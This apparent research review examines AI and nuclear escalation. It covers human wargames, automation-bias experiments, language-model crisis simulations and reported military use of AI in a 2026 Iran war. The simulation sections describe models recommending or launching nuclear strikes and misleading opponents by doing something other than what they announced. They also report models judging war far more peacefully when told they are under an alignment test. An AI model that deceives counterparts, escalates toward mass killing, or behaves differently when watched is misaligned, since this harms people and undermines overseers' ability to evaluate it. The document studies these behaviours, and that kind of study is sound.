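The scenario favored automation because the participants knew the system was on. A real British government would probably have to judge whether Putin was lying, and he would have good reason to lie because a fake system might frighten NATO without any risk of malfunction. The experiments do suggest that some politicians would be more cautious if they believed him. This could tempt a government to build such a system, although the public's fear of accidents shows that some people would also see the danger.

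### Wargames with autonomous weapons

Armed forces have more opportunity to automate conventional weapons than nuclear launch. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems to examine how such automation might affect deterrence. Players changed their systems' degree of autonomy during the conflict to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to unintended escalation.

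RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Suppose a warship turns away to show that its captain wants to avoid a fight. An opposing captain might understand at once, but software that tracks only the ship's weapons and range might still classify it as a threat.

The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that an attack on a crewed ship kills people, which makes it harder for their government to do nothing. RAND described the study as exploratory. A wargame like this can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how often real forces would take it.

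### Wargames with cyberattacks on nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game many times and varied one feature, which allows firmer comparisons. Over about two years, 580 people played in 115 teams. Most were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbor stirs up an uprising in a disputed region, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. In the second, the neighbor invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 types of action. They faced no live opponent, and their choices in the first crisis did not affect the second.

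The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyberattack that was very likely to stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second were told that the neighbor had the same kind of attack against them. Teams in the third had the attack and were told that the neighbor had it too, and teams in the fourth neither had the attack nor faced one.

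| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyberattack and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only nine of the 97 teams that played the second crisis used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the cyberattack. About half of the teams had it, so that pattern had well under a 1% chance of arising by luck. The other differences are less certain. The gap between 21% and 11% is a difference of a few teams, and the gap in nuclear alerts during the first crisis could easily be chance.

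These results are evidence against the idea that a government will use its weapons early if it fears losing control of them. None of the teams that had only the weakness used theirs early. Many players on those teams said the weakness had made them more restrained, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams with the cyberattack were bolder. In their written plans for the second crisis, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign. Of these, 39 included the cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces.

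Schneider and colleagues attribute this boldness to overconfidence. That is only partly convincing, since these teams were told in the game materials that the cyberattack would probably succeed. The teams without a cyberattack available provide stronger evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of them still included one on the neighbor's nuclear command in their second plan, although they had no information that it would work.

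AI that seemed able to locate a rival's missile launchers could have a similar effect, because it would also give leaders a chance to disarm the rival. The game suggests that leaders might underestimate how uncertain success would be. But the game involved a cyberattack, and a cabinet might be more skeptical of an AI system's target list than of a weapon its own agencies had built.

Some teams loosened control of their own weapons because they feared the neighbor's cyberattack. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the neighbor so. Another planned to emphasize "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. A third, whose plan relied on a cyberattack capability it had not been given, wanted to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack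 or lost the war.

These plans fit the theory that a government worried about losing contact with its forces will delegate or automate. But an ordinary equipment failure could look like a successful cyberattack, and a commander with standing orders might have nobody to ask. The examples come from individual written plans, so they show that experienced people find automation attractive under this kind of pressure, but they don't reliably show how common that is.

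### Trust in a machine's advice

Most governments that discuss AI in nuclear command promise that a person will make the decision. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that a human in the loop is not enough, because people often trust machines too much (automation bias). The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

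People have died both when operators relied too much on automation and when they wrongly rejected it. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defense missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in automated identification and partly to operators' habit of relying on automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

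To measure how people use such advice, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and with part of the aircraft hidden.

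In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether its answer was right.

People switched 23% of the time. Their trust in an AI adviser varied with how much they knew about AI. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching rose from 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25% for those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

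The average participant, however, got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so switching on the advice of a well-tested system would often have been sensible. The 23% figure measures how much people relied on advice, including when the advice was right.

People switched most often when advised by a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to follow an adviser who sounds qualified.

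### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's answer against a guide.

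Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4 to 12%) and 18% for the public (15 to 21%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

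The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and whether it was human or AI made little difference. This is close to what an armed force would want, because the amount of testing is a better guide to reliability than whether the adviser is a machine.

Military education may have caused the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They also took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's errors. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences but not for motivation, and cadets have more reason than paid survey participants to take aircraft identification seriously.

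Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These rates are probably too high, because the number of trials is about what we would expect if the researchers had included every easy round with AI advice. Some of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may already have given the answer the AI recommended.

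In the experiment, the AI was often wrong and participants saw its advice only a few times, whereas a missile-warning officer might use a system that is right thousands of times before its first serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. More reliable warning software could therefore make officers less likely to catch its remaining errors.

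The experiment also tested only whether people follow a wrong suggestion, not whether they fail to act when a system gives no alert. In missile warning, such a failure would mean overlooking a real attack because the system had not flagged it, even though another source showed signs of one.

### From imaginary crises to real ones

People in these studies were rested, had not spent days following a war, and faced no danger whatever they chose. Real fear might make a leader more careful than a player, or more likely to take the first option that promised safety. The studies can't show which effect fear would have, so the 9% of teams that used nuclear weapons should not be read as an estimate of how often real cabinets would use them.

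Comparisons between groups are more useful, because every group knew the crisis was imaginary. If only the teams given a cyberattack option use nuclear weapons, the artificial setting alone can't explain the difference. It might still affect the size of the difference, for example if players try a cyberattack partly because it is the most interesting option they have.

Wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do in that people have to argue with each other. A player in one of the games by Schneider and colleagues reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A survey would have recorded that player's preference but not the teammates' decision to block it, although an American president's advisers would have no power to overrule the president.

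Using experts does not fully solve the problem. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 experimental results in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98% of the time. But the MPs in their own study differed from the public on whether automation made the threat more believable. In the cyberattack games, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, compared with three of the 49 without one. These numbers are too small to show that teams with experts were more aggressive, but they are also no evidence that expertise made teams safer.

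The studies also differ on whether new technology leads to escalation. Speed caused escalation in RAND's game, while most of the cabinets in the cyberattack games did not use nuclear weapons. The games' designs explain some of the difference. Teams without a live opponent could not get caught in a rapid exchange of fire, and they had time to discuss each plan. A cabinet receiving reports from autonomous forces already in combat might get caught in such an exchange and lack the time to discuss its plans.

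The studies also conflict on whether automation signals resolve. Players in RAND's game and several teams in the cyberattack games expected a rival to read greater autonomy as resolve. The British MPs, who were responding to a rival's automation, were somewhat more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would carry out its threat. A government that automated its weapons to look determined might therefore gain less than it expected, while still taking on the full risk of a malfunction.

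## Simulated crises played by language models

Schneider and colleagues needed about two years to gather 115 teams for their cabinet games. With language models as players, researchers can repeat the same kind of game as often as they like, changing one detail at a time. Some researchers do this to find out how models would behave if armed forces relied on them. Others hope that models can stand in for human players.

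### How a simulation works

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead an invented country. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. Each copy received a description of its country's history and goals, figures such as military capacity, and a list of 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks to a full nuclear attack.

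Each game lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing one day. Every copy first wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions and could send messages. The program revealed all the moves at once. A separate model, GPT-3.5, summarized the consequences, and the summary was added to the next day's instructions. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one game proves little. The researchers therefore ran ten games for each combination of model and opening situation (neutral, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack).

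They then gave every action points according to its severity:

| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The escalation score for a turn is the average of the eight countries' point totals. A country that takes one de-escalatory step, one act of posturing and one non-violent escalation gets 14 points. The models were not shown the points.

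The weights are a matter of judgment. A nuclear attack counts the same as five non-violent escalations, so enough milder actions can outweigh it. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4, even though Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 never did.

### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues tested five models. Every model's average score rose between the start and end of the game in every situation, although most increases were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral situation. All five models built up their armed forces. In the neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none.

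The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, and it once justified one with "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't normally offer such a model to the public, but the result suggests that the later training accounts for much of the other models' restraint.

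*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In 80 simulated games for each setup, a single model wrote out a whole team's discussion and then its decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

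These counts treat firing on a ship and raising factory output as equally important. The models also reacted strangely to changes in their instructions. When the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. But describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when instructed to argue.

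### Nuclear crises between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, gave newer models a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

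Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. Both sides moved at once, and the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game.

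| Model (14 games each) | Reached 450, limited nuclear use, or higher | Reached 850, a threat against cities, or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use, a widely repeated figure. It counts every game in which either side took an action scored at 450 or more. Two actions above that score, the threat to strike cities and the final warning, don't involve firing a weapon. Payne mentions three cases of a model making such a threat before anyone had used a weapon, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be somewhat lower.

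Only three moves ended in all-out nuclear war, and two were accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the program had done so. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the program raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

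GPT-5.2 reached the 450 level in all eight games with a deadline but in only one of the six without, where it typically peaked at moving tactical weapons forward. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one of them, Payne told the models that "The side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model could hardly have followed those instructions without using nuclear weapons. Gemini's deliberate all-out war came in this scenario, by the fourth turn.

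The scoring also encouraged escalation. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make giving in harder for models than escalating. A simpler explanation is that a model making a concession would lose territory whenever its opponent did anything tougher, and the rules gave it little in return. The rules did not force models to escalate, though. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in the games without a deadline, and lost every one it played against another model.

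The models also misled each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the nuclear range it usually went further. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves. When Claude played itself, each side treated the other's threats as believable, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. If real opponents reasoned like this, making a threat more believable would not necessarily make it safer.

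### One decision at a time

A long game makes it hard to tell which detail caused a decision, so Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked for single decisions, on a much larger scale, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on military decision systems. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which gave about 380,000 answers.

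In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, from Z.ai, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

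The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42% of the prompts. An officer who asked it a question only once would not know that a second run might recommend a diplomatic note instead of a nuclear threat.

The rate of nuclear options depended more on the country than on the wording. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since North Korea and Pakistan rely more on nuclear threats than some other countries. Adding one sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek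 and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The added sentences had no clear effect on the other five models.

A model's behavior in simulated crises is also a poor predictor of its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Every model almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

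### The same crisis in Japanese

The language of a prompt can affect a model's decisions more than anything Jensen and colleagues varied. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised Alpha, the only nuclear-armed country in a two-player game, with one of ten rounds left. Launching would destroy the other country and win the game at once, with no retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often five of the models launched in 30 runs for each combination of model and language.

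| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other four models launched in most runs regardless of language. Japanese made a difference only to some of the models that already hesitated in English.

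Rian Touchent, a language researcher in Paris, then tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was in English both times. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or civilian deaths. A plausible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims and models learn this in training, but this is hard to check without access to the training data. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so some of the difference in the main experiment might come from the translation.

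A less noticed result is that Claude Sonnet's launch rate also depended on whether the prompt specified a language for its reasoning. Without such an instruction, it launched in 40% of the same English runs. Asking it to write its analysis in English, which it would probably have done anyway, more than doubled the rate.

### Making models less aggressive

Small changes can make a model less aggressive as well as more aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the prompt or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choices are, and ran each version ten times.

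| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | just under 6 | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to consider de-escalation also reduced nuclear attacks from about six in the ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because an ordinary user can make these changes for free.

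Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It covered one small model, and its score didn't measure whether a country achieved anything, so a country that gave up everything it valued would score very well. Lowering the temperature also helps only if the aggressive choice is unlikely. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run of Touchent's game, and a lower temperature would probably make it launch more reliably. In Jensen's benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often.

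A user who wants a more aggressive answer can change the prompt just as easily. A planner in a hurry might get one by accident, by writing that only 12 hours are left.

### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in several of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the designs while keeping the model the same.

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
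| Payne, no deadline | Leads an invented superpower | Reached the 450 level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Leads an invented superpower | Reached the 450 level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Advises the only nuclear-armed side in a board game | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, and an average game had about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. That is far below 95%, but it shows why a rate per game can be much higher than a rate per answer.

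The rest of the difference comes from the scenarios. Touchent left out retaliation and any penalty for killing people, and told the models that their leaders expected them to win. Jensen's scenarios named real countries and always offered a way to avoid escalating. Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear use did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues think their results are consistent with that taboo. Both can be right about their own experiments, but neither provides a rate that anyone could apply to a real crisis.

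### Do the models know it is a game?

Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The launch rates therefore exclude refusal, the most natural response of some models. A model that treats the crisis as a game may also launch because the people it would kill are imaginary. The same problem arises with human players, but researchers can at least ask them afterward whether they took the crisis seriously.

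Models can also become more cautious when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given its chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and likely civilian and military casualties. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and lowered it in all 20 models. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it. A model could therefore seem much more peaceful in a recognizable safety test than it would be when a planner uses it.

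### Menus and strategic texts

A fixed list of answers makes results easy to count, but it can omit sensible options that real leaders have, such as phoning the other side or waiting for more information. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts. The models chose it in 19% of answers about crises and in 14 of 24 about arms control, where all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. If the only choices are yes and no, a model that would propose conditional cooperation has to refuse or concede.

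Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may also be aggressive because they learn from scholars of international relations, who write more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down. Payne adds that Cold War strategists often discussed tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Nobody has tested this explanation by training two otherwise identical models on different texts.

Payne finds support in the games for Schelling's ideas about commitment and for Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder. But the models' training data almost certainly included discussions of both, and the menu of actions they chose from was adapted from Kahn's ladder. Their behavior is therefore much weaker evidence for these ideas than similar behavior from someone who had never heard of them.

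*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students who were given the same briefings and options in four exercises, on Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and so sounded little like Cold War strategists. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. With three to six options per question, random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33% of the time, so the models' agreement with the students in the second round was hardly better than chance. The exercises included no nuclear options, and the human participants were students rather than senior officials, but this is one of the few direct comparisons between people and recent models.

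### Old models

Developers have superseded every model that Rivera and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues tested, and all three in Payne's games. They have also superseded the GPT, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen versions in Jensen's benchmark, and most of the models in Touchent's study. Chupilkin's experiment included several of the successors, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but it did not involve nuclear weapons, and newer models than those already exist.

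Newer models are not necessarily safer or more like people. Among the models that Lamparth and colleagues compared, the newer ones matched the experts on fewer actions. Sensitivity to framing has also persisted across several generations, from GPT-3.5 to the models of mid-2026, so it seems safer to generalize about than any particular launch rate.

### Playing a state or advising a person

In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect immediately, whereas governments that discuss using AI in nuclear matters mostly have decision support in mind. Rivera and colleagues also distinguished between the two uses. They thought advice was more likely and safer, but warned that a busy official might come to approve whatever the model proposed, a form of automation bias.

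None of these experiments measured how the advice affects the person who reads it. A president might ignore a recommendation to launch but still accept the model's assessment that the enemy is about to back down. Errors of that kind could do harm even if the model never recommends using a nuclear weapon, and they may matter more than the launch rates. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 regularly predicted more restraint from its opponents than they showed, and in one game Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness just before losing to a nuclear threat.

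A better test would put real officers through a simulated crisis, give only some of them a model's advice, and compare the two groups' decisions. It could also vary whether the model gives one recommendation or several conflicting ones. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and researchers hoped to avoid both problems by using models instead of people.

### Helping planners understand escalation

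In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the conservative Heritage Foundation argues for using models in this advisory role. He accepts that people must make the decision and cites the 95% figure as a reason. But planners have to guess how an enemy would react to an attack, and Peters thinks models could help them guess better.

In Peters's invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese decision-making might put the chance of large conventional attacks on American bases at 68%, no response at 20%, a nuclear attack on Guam at 10% and one on Hawaii at 2%. Commanders would treat these numbers as one input among several.

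Nobody could check whether events that a model rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. Analysts would need dozens of similar crises to do so, and there has never been an attack like this one. The model's estimates might also change with the wording or language of the question, as the answers in the experiments did. A commander might still give "10%" more weight than a colleague's "unlikely" because it looks like a measurement.

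Peters also wants the model to include profiles of individual Chinese leaders. The older models that Lamparth and colleagues tested could not even play pacifists differently from sociopaths. In Payne's games, each model kept its own style whether it led the cautious president's country or the unpredictable premier's. Payne takes this as a sign that the models were not just acting out Cold War roles, but it also counts against using a model to imitate a particular leader.

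Human experts have no record of predicting nuclear war either, so Peters can fairly ask whether models would do worse. Researchers can test this by collecting forecasts during real crises, before anyone knows the outcome. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) did this with the early stages of that year's Middle East conflict, giving models only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving several actors, and Peters's question about China is mostly of the second kind.

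Models could still be useful to planners without giving probabilities. An analyst could ask for 20 ways in which Beijing might misread the attack on Hainan, then check each one against intelligence and discard the implausible ones. The exercise would be worthwhile if even one suggestion pointed to a radar that also serves China's nuclear forces. Payne similarly recommends running thousands of games to explore how crises might unfold, provided that researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't.

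This works best in peacetime, when analysts have weeks to check the suggestions. Peters also describes a commander using a model to compare nuclear strike options after China has used a nuclear weapon. The commander would have very little time to rephrase the question, and might not discover that the answer depended on its wording.

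## What armed forces have put into service

Armed forces already use language models in real wars, but it is harder to establish what the models do there because different kinds of sources prove different things. An official statement shows what a government is willing to admit or wants others to believe. A contract record shows that an armed force bought something, but not that it works or that anyone uses it. Press reports rely heavily on anonymous sources. Much of the rest is inference. For example, people infer that a missile may contain AI because it has to recognize ships and AI is good at that.

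### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026, and American officials acknowledge that AI helped them choose targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that people approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. A military spokesman described a more modest role, in which AI organizes data and suggests "points of interest" for analysts to examine, according to a press report reposted as Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*.

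The main tool reporters name is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data in one program. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, told GZERO Media (2026) that it takes in more than 179 data feeds. She said it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterward. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people familiar with the operations who said tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

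A system that processes 5,000 targets a day processes one every 17 seconds. If analysts spent ten minutes checking each target, they would need about 830 hours a day, or about 100 people working eight-hour shifts. At the old rate, about 20 people could have done the checking. Manson says the military's ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Processing a target doesn't mean attacking it, though, and the number of people who check the results is not public.

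Early in the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from about 120 children to 180 people in all. Many critics blamed AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings said the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the inquiry found that staff had missed an analyst's note about the school and that their computer systems did not share data.

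The evidence so far points to outdated data more than to a chatbot. But a database that doesn't record that a building has become a school may also fail to record that a radar now serves nuclear forces, and software that processes that data faster would pass on the error faster.

### Commercial AI on classified networks

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a rapid expansion of AI across the American military. The Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. That averages at most a few prompts per user per week, so many users probably use it only occasionally.

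The Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), U.S. forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran within hours of President Trump announcing that the government would stop using them. The Pentagon then allowed six months to remove the tools, which suggests they had become hard to replace.

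*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon turned to another supplier, OpenAI. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported February deal for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and May agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon for AI on classified networks. A model on an ordinary network can summarize regulations and news, but on a classified network staff can also give it intercepted messages and reports from spies. The deals show that the military has access to these products, but not which offices use them or whether nuclear planners do.

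### American nuclear systems

There is much less evidence of AI in American nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, defense analysts who wrote about the subject in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work on AI had continued in cybersecurity for NC3.

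Official testimony from a year earlier fits their judgment. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators that his command needed data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in nuclear systems. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, quotes this testimony and lists places where AI may already be in use, including diagnostics for the radios and terminals that carry nuclear orders, and maintenance and planning for the B-52 bomber. Maintenance software largely meets Lin's conditions for lower-risk uses, but a wrong diagnosis of a communications terminal could be more serious if it hid a fault until a crisis.

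Two sources suggest that AI has gone further. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in nuclear weapons and missile defense, among other fields. Work on nuclear weapons could be anything from ordering spare parts to analyzing a warning, so the hint proves little. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US arms control officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. However, a former official's view is weaker evidence than a contract or a test report.

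AI could also come close to nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there, even while adding AI to nuclear systems remained a low priority. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks. If it does, software bought for conventional planning may end up sharing data with nuclear systems.

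### China, India and Russia

The table grades the main claims about AI in nuclear and closely related systems. The entries on China and India draw on Saalman's survey.

| Country | Reported use of AI | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cybersecurity for NC3 | Statement by outside analysts |
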